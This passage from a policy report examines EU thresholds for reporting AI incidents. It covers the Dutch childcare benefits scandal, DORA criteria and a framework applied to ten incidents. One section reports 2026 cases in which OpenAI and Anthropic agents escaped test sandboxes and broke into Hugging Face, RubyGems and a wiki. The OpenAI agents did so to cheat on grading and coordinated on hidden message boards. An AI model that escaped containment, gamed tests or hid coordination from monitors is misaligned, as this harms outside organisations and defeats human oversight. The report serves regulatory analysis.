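| 200 | 0 | Not met |

The result depends on a number that NIS2 does not contain. Scaling the number to each state's population would make the test even cruder, because an evenly spread harm would then count as significant either in every state or in none.

Counting the people affected isn't enough either, since giving 200 people the wrong opening hours matters less than giving two people the wrong medicine. Legislators would have to specify which harms count and how serious they must be. But that is a harm test, and requiring a second state could only remove cases from it. Under the replacement proposal, that requirement would remove grave failures that stay inside one country. Under the addition proposal, companies would still report those failures, and the two-state test would also bring in milder harms. Because harm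 crosses borders so easily, it would bring in a great many unless "significant" were defined strictly.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The invented welfare case has a close real counterpart. In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities, which also pay childcare benefits, adopted a "risk classification model" that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model was partly self-learning and that the officials who used it could not see what lay behind a score. The model gave applicants higher risk scores if they lacked Dutch citizenship. When it selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefits and investigated them. Even a missing signature could lead to a demand for large sums, payable at once. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes.

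The scandal became public in 2018 and brought down the government in 2021. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for redress and the state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the progress report *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). The government has budgeted €11.3 billion for redress over several years, according to its answers published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

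The number of victims is in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. In a letter to parliament, the state secretary responsible rejected this as incorrect and incomplete (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). Subtracting 20,000 would still leave almost 24,000 parents.

Amnesty International blames this harm not only on the model but also on harsh rules, rigid interpretations of the law and pressure to recover enough money to cover the cost of the fraud checks. It is unclear how many of the recognised parents the model had selected. But the misuse of nationality data went on for years. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the tax office should have deleted its records of second nationalities in 2014 but still held them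 for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018. The Dutch data protection authority published its findings in July 2020, seven years after the tax office adopted the model.

On its most natural reading, the two-state test excludes this case, because a Dutch authority was deciding about Dutch benefits. However, in July 2026 the Dutch Ministry of Finance was supporting about 1,700 affected parents abroad, 50.4% of them in Belgium and 6.1% in Germany. If the test counts victims by where they live now, the roughly 860 parents in Belgium might amount to a significant impact on a second state. The Netherlands also had to agree with Belgium on a pause in debt collection.

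However, this support is for people who emigrated before the end of 2021, and many of them probably still lived in the Netherlands when they lost the money. The duty to report would then depend on how many victims later moved to another member state, which nobody could have known in 2013.

Article 3(49)(c) of the AI Act, the category for rights infringements, fits the case much better, although the act did not exist at the time. Enforcement Tracker, a database of data protection fines, records a fine of €2.75 million under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), imposed partly because the tax office had used nationality data unnecessarily for automatic risk classification. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* quotes the data protection authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, as saying that in this case "unlawful processing with an algorithm has violated the right to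 non-discrimination".

The discriminatory scoring very clearly infringed EU law that protects fundamental rights. The case should also meet the European Commission's condition of significant interference on a large scale. Because the scoring itself was the infringement, nobody would have to work out how many evictions the model had caused. The tax office could object that the model had worked as designed, but the Commission's draft probably covers discriminatory designs too.

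A duty to report might still not have helped. The tax office had its own programmers working on the model, so it would probably have counted as both provider and deployer and would have had to report itself. Whistle-blowers, lawyers and the National Ombudsman had raised the alarm without much effect, and an agency that ignored them might also have ignored a reporting rule. But failing to report would have been illegal under the harm test and probably lawful under the two-state test.

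### How the financial sector combines reach with other criteria

EU financial law uses cross-border reach as one criterion among several. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out when banks and other firms must report a computer failure as "major" under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The failure must have affected critical services, such as the systems behind an important function or a service that requires a licence. In addition, one of two conditions must hold:

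- someone has gained malicious, unauthorised access to the firm's systems, and this may lead to data losses;
- the incident meets at least two of the six thresholds in the following table.

| Criterion | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of normal daily transactions; there are similar tests for financial counterparts and especially important clients |
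| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, a likely breach of regulatory requirements, or a likely loss of clients that matters to the business |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours' downtime for systems that support critical functions |
| Geographical spread | An impact in two or more member states |
| Data | An effect on data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
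| Cost | More than €100,000, actual or likely |

Under DORA, crossing a border is neither necessary nor sufficient for an incident to be classed as major and so reportable. If a Slovenian bank's payment system is down for three hours and 15% of its clients can't pay, the bank must report the failure even if nobody outside Slovenia notices. If another bank's app fails for ten minutes for a few hundred clients in six countries, geographical spread alone does not make the failure major. Meeting one more threshold would make it major, and some thresholds are low, such as the one for reputation, which a story in the press is enough to meet.

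The European Commission explains in the regulation's preamble that geographical spread should focus on cross-border impact because the other criteria capture impact within a single state. In NIS2, by contrast, the only alternative to the two-state test is the capacity test, and a grave failure within one state can easily fall short of it.

A similar rule for public benefits could have covered the Dutch case even if it affected only one member state. The discriminatory scoring lasted far longer than 24 hours, and compensation was likely to cost far more than €100,000. But the tax office would first have had to recognise that something was wrong.

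Gomez and colleagues praise DORA's thresholds as measurable and graduated, and in those respects the thresholds are clearly better than an undefined "significant impact". But not all of them suit AI. The cost threshold is based on the firm's own losses, and a biased credit-scoring system may cost a bank nothing until somebody complains.

DORA separately determines which other member states should be told about a major incident. An incident is relevant to another state's authorities if its root cause lies in that state or if it has a significant impact on clients, branches or shared infrastructure there. A Danish bank's outage can therefore be relevant to the Irish authorities if an Irish supplier caused it, even if every affected client is Danish.

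### Counting users across the whole EU

The thresholds for some digital companies under NIS2 do not depend on how many member states an incident affects. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), a partial failure of a cloud service is significant if it lasts more than an hour and affects more than 5% of the service's users in the EU or more than one million of them, whichever number is smaller. The 5% threshold therefore applies to services with fewer than 20 million EU users. Online marketplaces, search engines and social networks have the same user thresholds, but no one-hour minimum.

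A million affected users count equally toward the user threshold whether they all live in Spain or are spread across 27 countries. Meeting that threshold is only one of several ways an incident can qualify as significant. An incident that causes or could cause a single death also qualifies, however few users it affects.

The EU would need to change the definition of a user before it could apply this to AI. The regulation counts customers and the people or organisations associated with business customers who use the service. In the Dutch case, the users were tax officials, while the victims were parents who probably did not know the model existed. A threshold for AI would have to count the people about whom a system makes or supports decisions.

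Another part of the regulation would transfer more easily to AI incidents. A company that can't calculate how many users an incident has affected must use its estimate of the possible maximum, so it can't avoid reporting by saying it doesn't know the number. With the same rule, the two-state test would exclude almost no incidents involving EU-wide AI services, because the possible maximum nearly always includes people in a second state.

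Both regulations can also count two or more incidents within six months as one if they have the same apparent root cause. For the digital companies, however, only financial losses are added together. Suppose a fault slows a cloud service with 10 million users in the EU for 90 minutes in March and again for 90 minutes in May, affecting 300,000 different people each time. Each incident is below the 5% threshold of 500,000 users. Together they exceed it, but they become significant only if their combined cost passes the threshold for financial loss, which is at most €500,000.

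DORA is stricter with repeated failures. A bank must check every month whether recurring incidents collectively meet the ordinary criteria for a major one, including those on clients and duration. Only the smallest firms and some other entities are exempt. DORA's approach suits AI better, because a fault in a model can recur wherever people use it. Still, each bank adds up only its own incidents. If one hiring tool discriminates against two applicants at each of 300 employers, no employer will find the pattern by searching its own records.

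### Who can see how far a failure has spread

Suppose employers in Lyon, Ghent and Porto all buy that hiring tool. The Lyon employer may notice that the tool rejects qualified women, but knows nothing about applicants in Ghent or Porto. The tool's provider knows it has customers in three countries, but may not know which applicants those employers rejected or why. The French authority will probably hear only about Lyon. Somebody has to combine what these organisations know to establish that the failure affects more than one state.

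If the definition of a serious incident required two affected states, neither the Lyon employer nor the Ghent employer would have anything to report to the provider until it knew about the other's case. The provider could connect the two cases, but it might never hear from either employer.

A provider with detailed usage data can check how often the fault occurred in each country, but many providers lack such data. If customers run the software on their own servers, the provider may see no usage at all, and a company's billing address doesn't show where its applicants live. DORA makes some allowance for missing data. A bank must consider effects that reach other states through its suppliers or market infrastructure, but only "to the extent such information is available".

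A register of where companies operate would help authorities apply the two-state test. NIS2 requires covered companies to give authorities a list of the member states where they provide relevant services, and to report changes within two weeks. Such a list shows where a fault could do harm, not where it has, but an authority could use it to decide which other member states to ask after a first report from Lyon.

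Waiting for significant harm in a second state also delays reporting. If "significant" meant ten victims and victims were spread in proportion to population, the second-worst-hit state would on average reach ten only after about 66 people had been harmed across the EU. For a service with 95% of its users in one state and the rest in a second, the total would be about 200.

The Commission is best placed to count the member states an incident affects, because national authorities should tell it about every serious incident. But it can do this only after companies have reported, so it makes more sense to count the states after a report than to make the count a condition for reporting.

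### Harm outside the EU does not count

Victims outside the EU do not count towards the two-state test. Of the parents abroad whom the Dutch government supports, 16.5% live in Curaçao, which belongs to the Kingdom of the Netherlands but is outside the EU, 10.2% in the United Kingdom and 4.5% in Turkey. None of them would count towards a second member state. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice in Ireland, Britain and Canada would also have affected only one member state.

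Counting only effects in member states is reasonable for emergency coordination, since no EU body is responsible for patients in Toronto. But it is a mistake for early warning, because a fault that harms people in Canada this week may harm people in France next week if both countries use the same model.

The harm test is only slightly better. Article 3(49) contains no territorial limit, but Article 73 directs reports to the member states where the incident occurred, so no member state would receive a report of an incident that occurred only in Canada. The EU would need a separate rule on foreign incidents whichever threshold it chose.

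### Could national authorities deal with national failures?

Defenders of the two-state test can reply that it rightly leaves purely national failures to national authorities. Dutch authorities know Dutch benefits law, the Dutch parliament can summon the ministers responsible, and the Commission's small AI teams would have had little to add. This is a good argument about who should respond to a failure, but national authorities also have to find out about it, and they often can't unless someone is required to report it.

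The tax office's secret fraud list is a good example. The list, which was separate from the risk classification model, contained the names of 270,000 people, including children. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office black list flouted privacy rules for seven years, says watchdog* (2021) reports that the office used it from 2013 until 2020. The data protection authority later found that a forerunner had been in place since 2001. Although the regulator was in the same country as the list for almost two decades, it was the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws that revealed it in 2020. Amnesty International found that oversight bodies could not obtain meaningful information about the risk classification model either.

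Other reporting duties would not reliably fill the gap. The GDPR requires organisations to report personal data breaches, but these are security failures, such as lost or leaked files. The tax office used nationality data unlawfully, but this was not such a breach because the data stayed where the office intended.

Each member state could instead pass its own law on reporting national AI failures. A provider would then face up to 27 thresholds. As in the case of the employers in Lyon and Ghent, it would have to know whether a failure had crossed a border before it could tell which law applied. Governments would also write the rules for their own agencies' failures, and a government that depends on a fraud-scoring system has little reason to make those rules strict.

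A failure in one country can also matter to other countries before it harms anyone in them. In 2015, a benefits agency elsewhere in the EU considering nationality as a risk factor could have learned a great deal from the Dutch experience, but the scandal did not become public until 2018.

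## Incidents with little visible damage: AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems several times while the two companies were training or testing them. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a long task by itself. The known damage is small and mostly involves some private data, about four days without new registrations at a software registry, and a forgotten website full of machine-written messages. There are no reports of injuries or of lost essential services. But these events prompted the European Commission's first use of its new powers over general-purpose models, which makes them a hard case for any reporting threshold that only large incidents meet.

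### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents ran in sandboxes, virtual computers that should have had no connection to the internet. They also had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and searched other companies' systems for the answers to their test. Over several days they ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They gained full control of one server, obtained a limited amount of private data and acquired credentials for the company's messaging platform.

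The agents were in effect cheating on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198. Many agents had already found the right answer but kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy a stricter check that OpenAI's grading did not include. Some agents refused to take part, and one hesitated to run unauthorised code but did so when another agent told it to.

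Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had informed law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent was responsible. OpenAI identified the agent as its own on 20 July, a day after one of its alarms went off, and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. In an update a week later, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services. At that point it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in.

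Warning signs had appeared for weeks before the breach. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal software service. The security team rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board, but the people leading the response did not realise the board existed. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new one. OpenAI already had monitors that check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It now estimates that the current version of those monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

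### RubyGems and the German-language wiki

The public learned of two other OpenAI cases only because independent researchers investigated. The earlier attack hit RubyGems, a public registry of ready-made code for the Ruby programming language. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, recounts that on 12 May a member of the registry's security team announced a "major malicious attack" involving hundreds of packages. RubyGems closed registration to new users until 16 May and removed more than 500 malicious packages. Existing users could continue using the registry as normal.

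Four months later, researchers from the Nightingale Collective linked the attack to OpenAI's agents. They counted more than 2,000 packages submitted over two days, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI agents linked to RubyGems abuse campaign, researchers say* (2026). The agents had apparently used the registry to reach the internet indirectly and collected public information from British local government websites. At least six packages also contained code meant to obtain other users' access keys. RubyGems found no evidence that this had worked.

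OpenAI's account is milder. In BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters story, the company confirmed the incident but said its agents had used RubyGems to carry out "benign tasks" and retrieve public information, apparently during a training run. OpenAI also said it could not confirm that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September.

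The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "benign" describes only the assignment, and an agent assigned to collect council documents for a report can do so by abusing somebody else's server. On the attempted key theft, the researchers' evidence deserves more weight than OpenAI's inability to confirm it, because it comes from publicly available packages that others can check. But RubyGems thought the available evidence could not establish whether AI agents had made the packages.

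The German-language website was DSEwiki, a site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers found roughly 17,000 new posts on it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's agents had been using it as a message board to cheat on tests. The day after the researchers published their findings in September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

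The researchers also reported that OpenAI had never told RubyGems who was behind the attack. Willison sees two possible explanations, both bad: OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, or it found the attack and kept quiet. A stricter reporting rule could help when a company keeps quiet about an attack, but it would do little about attacks the company has not noticed.

### Three organisations or four incidents?

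Press reports give different figures for Anthropic. Constantin wrote in October that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) still gave that number in December. That figure matches what Anthropic disclosed over the summer, but it is out of date. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of a model hacking external systems during testing, BNN Bloomberg reported, so the correct count is four incidents.

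Anthropic's own report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers all four incidents. British government testers reported a separate case involving Claude, Anthropic's family of models, so the four are not a complete count. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

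OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that OpenAI believed it had closed, whereas Anthropic had accidentally left its environment open. A regulator that only counted victims would have no reason to treat these cases differently, although the first calls for stronger isolation and the second for checking the network settings before each test.

### What OpenAI told the AI Office

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office but had not filed a report on RubyGems by 18 September. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv and said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. It is unclear whether Anthropic filed reports on its four incidents.

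Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident, but Hennis's analysis of OpenAI's filings discusses a report about that incident. OpenAI may have filed the report after Euractiv's article appeared, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly. That reading would be defensible under Article 3(49) but riskier under the code of practice, which sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI knew about the RubyGems attack by 11 September at the latest, when it confirmed the incident to Reuters. If the attack was a serious breach, the five days had passed before Euractiv published its article.

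On 31 July, senior Commission officials said that AI developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). In early September, before the RubyGems revelations, the Commission warned developers to take incident reporting seriously.

On 16 September, OpenAI published its own voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misalignment, which roughly means models behaving in ways their developers did not intend. OpenAI released it with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

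Unlike the AI Act, this scheme can cover behaviour that has not led to any of the four harms in Article 3(49). That makes it a useful source for other developers. But OpenAI decides what to include, and outsiders have already found two cases that it had not made public.

### The Commission's questions

By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. Both companies had earlier handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to Constantin. The Commission's questions to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

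Uuk reports that the Commission asked for more information in November. Besides the number of incidents and where the EU was affected, it asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January, according to Stanciuc. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. By 6 December, it had not announced a finding or a fine against either company.

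Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers who think the AI Act exempts such research would dispute that. A case on those grounds would also not depend on whether the companies should have filed incident reports, so even if it succeeded, it might not clarify the reporting threshold.

The same sources said the Commission had wanted to know whether the breaches hit any organisations based in the EU, which bears directly on the two-state test. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups assert that AI systems attacked European IT systems, but there is little public detail to support or refute this. The German-language wiki is the most obvious candidate for a European target, although it may be run from outside Germany.

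If OpenAI's duty to report in July had depended on the two-state test, the company would have had to apply the test within days. OpenAI may have known more about the victims' locations than it made public, but in July it was still finding other accounts that its agents had entered, so it would have had to decide using an incomplete list of victims.

### How the cases score

The table below applies the current rules and the two cyber tests to each case. It assumes that the AI Act covers training and testing, which is unsettled because the scope of the research exemption is disputed.

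| Case | Article 3(49) | Code's cybersecurity tier | Capacity test | Two-state test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Disputed | Very likely met | Very probably not met | Uncertain |
| RubyGems | Probably not met | Uncertain | Very probably not met | Probably not met |
| German-language wiki | Probably not met | Uncertain, probably not met | Not met | Very probably not met |
| Claude, four incidents | Uncertain | Probably met in at least some | Probably not met | Uncertain |

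Bastians and Herbosch disagree with Fischer and Presta about how Article 3(49) applies to the Hugging Face incident. The incident might qualify under the article's fundamental rights category if the private data included personal data about people in the EU and somebody breached data protection law. In its summary, OpenAI does not specify whose data the agents obtained.

The code's cybersecurity tier covers the most incidents. Full control of a company's server together with access to private data would almost certainly count as a serious breach. Whether the RubyGems incident qualifies depends on whether an apparently unsuccessful attempt to steal keys is serious enough. The wiki incident may not involve a breach, because many wikis let anyone post.

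None of the cases seems to have come close to exceeding a member state's capacity to respond. Hugging Face contained the break-in with its own staff and AI tools, and RubyGems reopened registration within days. The wiki incident had no obvious bearing on any country's emergency resources.

The two-state test depends heavily on the word "significant", as the RubyGems case shows. Closing registration affected would-be users in every member state, so by number of countries alone this would be one of the largest AI incidents of the year. But a four-day wait for a new account is hardly a significant impact on any member state. Whether the Hugging Face break-in meets the test depends on which customers it affected and where they are. OpenAI's timeline mentions credentials taken from servers in four regions but does not name the regions.

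Under the replacement proposal, OpenAI would therefore have had to report at most the Hugging Face break-in, and it could have argued that even this was too small to report. The addition proposal would help very little, because neither scale test clearly covers any case here that the code's cybersecurity tier misses.

The Commission's behaviour suggests that this is the wrong result, though a defender of scale thresholds could argue that little harm occurred and the authorities have more important things to do. The Commission chose these incidents for its first information requests under the new powers, found the voluntary documents inadequate and then asked further questions. Publicity surely explains some of that interest, but the questions about security and monitoring are what a regulator would ask if it expected the next incident to be worse. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief,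 has warned that such incidents are likely to recur.

### Two reports on one break-in

Hugging Face may have had to report the intrusion to a national response team, in addition to OpenAI's report to the AI Office. If NIS2 covers Hugging Face's services, an intruder gaining full control of a server probably counts as a significant incident, even though the damage was small.

The two companies would have started reporting at different times and with different information. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI worked out who was responsible, so Hugging Face's 24-hour deadline would already have passed. Its first notice could have described the damage and the intruder's traces, but could not have identified the models involved. OpenAI could have identified the models and explained why they behaved that way, but would have relied on Hugging Face for much of the information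 about the damage. The authorities would have had a full account only if somebody matched the two reports.

This arrangement works even less well for RubyGems. The registry could not tell whether AI agents had made the packages, so it could at best have reported a flood of malicious code from unknown accounts. OpenAI, which had the information to identify its agents, had filed nothing by mid-September. The researchers connected the packages to OpenAI, partly because hundreds of package names contained the letters "oai".

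### Should companies have to report near misses?

The order of events is the best argument for wider reporting. The RubyGems attack came two months before the Hugging Face break-in in July, and agents in both cases used a service for distributing software packages to reach the internet. OpenAI's staff also saw unauthorised internet access in late May. An authority that had received reports on both earlier incidents would have had a fair description of the July break-in before it happened. It could have asked OpenAI to run its monitors on internal tests, or warned other labs to check theirs.

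Even with a report, the AI Office might have done nothing, because it could not enforce the rules before August and spam on a software registry may not have looked urgent. A warning about OpenAI's agents might not have led Anthropic to find its configuration error either. But other developers could have used what OpenAI later learned. For example, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the same setup and instructions as in ChatGPT. That finding is equally useful regardless of how many countries the incident affected.

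The main objection to compulsory near-miss reporting is that it would flood the authorities. During one of the training runs behind the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found agents increasingly searching for hidden files and testing the limits of their tools. If each blocked attempt counted as a near miss, a single run could produce thousands of reports, most of them useless. Ruohonen and colleagues defend voluntary near-miss reporting in EU cyber law for much the same reason.

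The Commission can fine the companies whose reports it receives, which can also discourage candour. A company that must report every near miss it finds has a reason to look less hard for them.

However, the comparison with cyber law is weaker than it appears. The agents did get into Hugging Face's systems, so cyber law would treat the break-in as an incident rather than a near miss, and probably as a significant incident that a covered company must report. People in AI policy call such events near misses because they did not lead to deaths or other grave harm, but cyber law does not require such harm before an incident must be reported.

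The duties for the most capable models also fall on few companies, whereas NIS2 covers whole sectors of the economy. If 15 companies, the upper end of the drafters' estimate, each sent one report a week, the AI Office would receive 780 a year, or about 22 for each member of its 36-person evaluation unit. That would be a substantial but manageable workload. The office could not read reports of a thousand blocked attempts per company per day.

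A compulsory rule could therefore require providers to report only when an agent entered an outside system without permission or escaped from a closed test environment, whether or not it did damage. Reporting blocked attempts could stay voluntary, or providers could summarise them a few times a year. This rule would probably have required about seven reports for the events described here, one each for Hugging Face, RubyGems and the unauthorised internet access in May, and four for Claude. The wiki would be a borderline case, since posting on an open website may not require permission.

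A company could apply this rule without knowing who the victims were, because it would not have to count countries or measure anyone's capacity. It would still have to notice what its agents do. Searching outside sources, as the code requires, is unlikely to be enough, because in these cases the most useful evidence was in OpenAI's own records of training and testing. A duty to report escapes would need a matching duty to monitor such records, because companies that checked less carefully would otherwise find fewer escapes to report.

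## Ten documented AI incidents measured against each threshold

A threshold that handles the agent break-ins badly might handle other kinds of failure well. Gomez and colleagues offer a wider sample. They designed rules for deciding when to escalate an AI incident to an international response, rather than when to report it, and tested them on ten real incidents to see what the rules would miss.

### Eight criteria and ten walkthroughs

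The framework is a flowchart. An assessor works through these questions in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does existing law exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
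5. Has it done a recognised kind of harm, and was the harm at least "severe", the fourth of five levels?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country with consequences for others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other AI systems may share?

The possible results are "escalate", "alert" and "discard". The eight criteria came from 27 candidates that the team took from AI law and from fields such as health, finance and aviation. The number of people affected counts only towards severity and did not become a separate criterion. The number of countries became part of criterion 6.

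The test imitates tabletop exercises, in which a response team talks through an emergency. For each incident, the researchers asked whether the framework would have reacted, at which criterion, and on what evidence. They then varied the details to see when the result changed. For example, the result for an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin changes from "discard" to "escalate" if it is confirmed that an AI model helped make the poison.

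Gomez and colleagues rated five incidents "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". The sample is small, and effectively smaller still because the tenth incident is part of the ninth. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently. They also designed the framework, picked the incidents and scored them themselves, with no outside panel to decide the right answers. The test is therefore useful for finding where such rules fail, but not for estimating how often they would be right.

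The table gives their results beside this report's own scores for the three EU thresholds. The scores show only whether an incident fits the wording of each test, regardless of whether a company had to report it at the time. "Capacity" means the ability to deal with the consequences. Only effects in EU member states count towards the two scale tests.

| Incident | Gomez and colleagues | Article 3(49) | Capacity test | Two-state test |
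| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. State-linked spying with Claude | Escalate | Probably not met: no known death or lasting disruption | Probably not met: Anthropic disrupted it | Probably met, if two of the target countries are in the EU |
| 2. Sexualised images made by Grok | Escalate | Probably met: large-scale interference with privacy and dignity | Unclear: nobody has measured the demand on police and victim support | Almost certainly met: millions of images on a platform used across the EU |
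| 3. Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Probably not met: a database flaw that researchers found first | Not met: Moltbook secured it within hours | Probably not met: no known misuse |
| 4. Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Met by single deaths or hospital stays with a likely causal link, not by the total | Unclear: nobody knows how much extra care users need | Almost certainly met, all the time |
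| 5. AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Probably not met: damage to one person's reputation | Not met: no public service affected | Not met: one victim |
| 6. Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | Not met: no confirmed AI role, and police stopped it | Not met: no effect in the EU | Not met: no effect in the EU |
| 7. Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Outside the act, which excludes military AI | Not met: no effect on services in the EU | Not met: the harm was in Gaza |
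| 8. School shooting in Canada after ChatGPT's systems flagged the attacker | Discard | Probably not met: AI noticed the danger but is not known to have caused it | Not met: no effect in the EU | Not met: no effect in the EU |
| 9. Russian influence campaign using AI-written news | Escalate | Uncertain: manipulation is not itself a listed harm | Probably not met: no sign of overwhelmed services | Probably met: several countries targeted, though the effect is hard to measure |
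| 10. Russian propaganda planted in AI training data | Escalate | Probably not met: false answers are not a listed harm | Probably not met: nothing that needs emergency help | Uncertain: wide reach, unknown effect |

### Why the two-state test looks so good here

The two-state test picks out four of the five incidents that the framework escalates and none of the others. Article 3(49) clearly or probably covers only two of those five, and it covers one of those two only through individual cases. Taken at face value, this is the best evidence so far for a scale threshold.

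The agreement is weaker than it looks, because some of it is built into the framework. In the longer companion paper, Gomez and colleagues break criterion 6 into smaller questions, the first of which is whether confirmed harm has occurred in two or more jurisdictions. A "yes" leads straight to "escalate". Since the framework is designed to find incidents that need international coordination, its agreement with a test that counts countries is to be expected.

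The sample also includes no grave civilian failure inside one country, like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which is the kind of case the two-state test handles worst. The framework is inconsistent about such cases. In the companion paper, severe harm is enough to escalate, so the Dutch scandal would probably qualify. The shorter paper requires both severe harm and spread across borders, so the scandal probably would not qualify under it.

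The capacity test clearly identifies none of the ten incidents. Part of Criterion 6 is whether the affected country has sufficient capacity, but the researchers concluded that nobody can judge this for AI during an incident, because no country has assessed its capacity in advance. Health authorities are better placed to judge, because states report every year on 15 capacities, using 35 indicators, under World Health Organization rules.

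Neither "alert" case meets any of the three thresholds, but both qualify under criterion 8, the near-miss question. Researchers got into Moltbook's database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens, some for agents with permission to use financial accounts. They reported the flaw before anyone is known to have exploited it. A regulator would not learn of such a case from a rule based on harm or scale.

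### The espionage campaign

The two-state test works best in the spying case. In September 2025, a group linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against critical infrastructure in several countries. The agent scouted targets, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code and extracted data largely by itself, while human operators stepped in at key decisions. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign.

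A harm test is poorly suited to spying because a competent spy leaves systems running. No one died in this campaign, and there is no report of permanently damaged infrastructure. But when an operation targets several countries at once, their neighbours need to know, since the same group may try the same methods on them next. The two-state test rightly covers the campaign, because its spread across countries is part of the danger.

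The test is also unusually easy to apply here, because Anthropic could presumably see from its own records which organisations the attackers targeted. But Anthropic developed the system, detected the attack, investigated it and published the findings, so outsiders could not verify its main claims. Gomez and colleagues also do not name the target countries, so it is uncertain whether two of them were in the EU.

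Even so, the case doesn't show that the EU needs scale as a reporting threshold. The code of practice's tier for serious cybersecurity breaches would very likely cover this campaign, however many countries it reached.

### Millions of images from Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, often as replies under the victim's own picture. Thousands of people did this without coordinating, so there was no single attacker to stop.

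Gomez and colleagues put the output at about 6,700 images an hour "at peak". The figure comes from the researcher Genevieve Oh, and according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) it is an average over a 24-hour analysis, so the true peak was probably higher. The New York Times (2026) counted 4.4 million Grok images in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women, an average of about 8,300 an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader method and arrived at just over three million.

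The framework rates a single image at level 2 or 3, too low to trigger escalation. That seems fair for some of the images, but not for those of children. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) gives an estimate of 23,000 images likely to depict minors. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 20,000 images from the last week of December and found some of children who looked younger than five. The severity scale rates an image of a child the same as one of an adult, so part of the problem is that it rates individual images of children too low.

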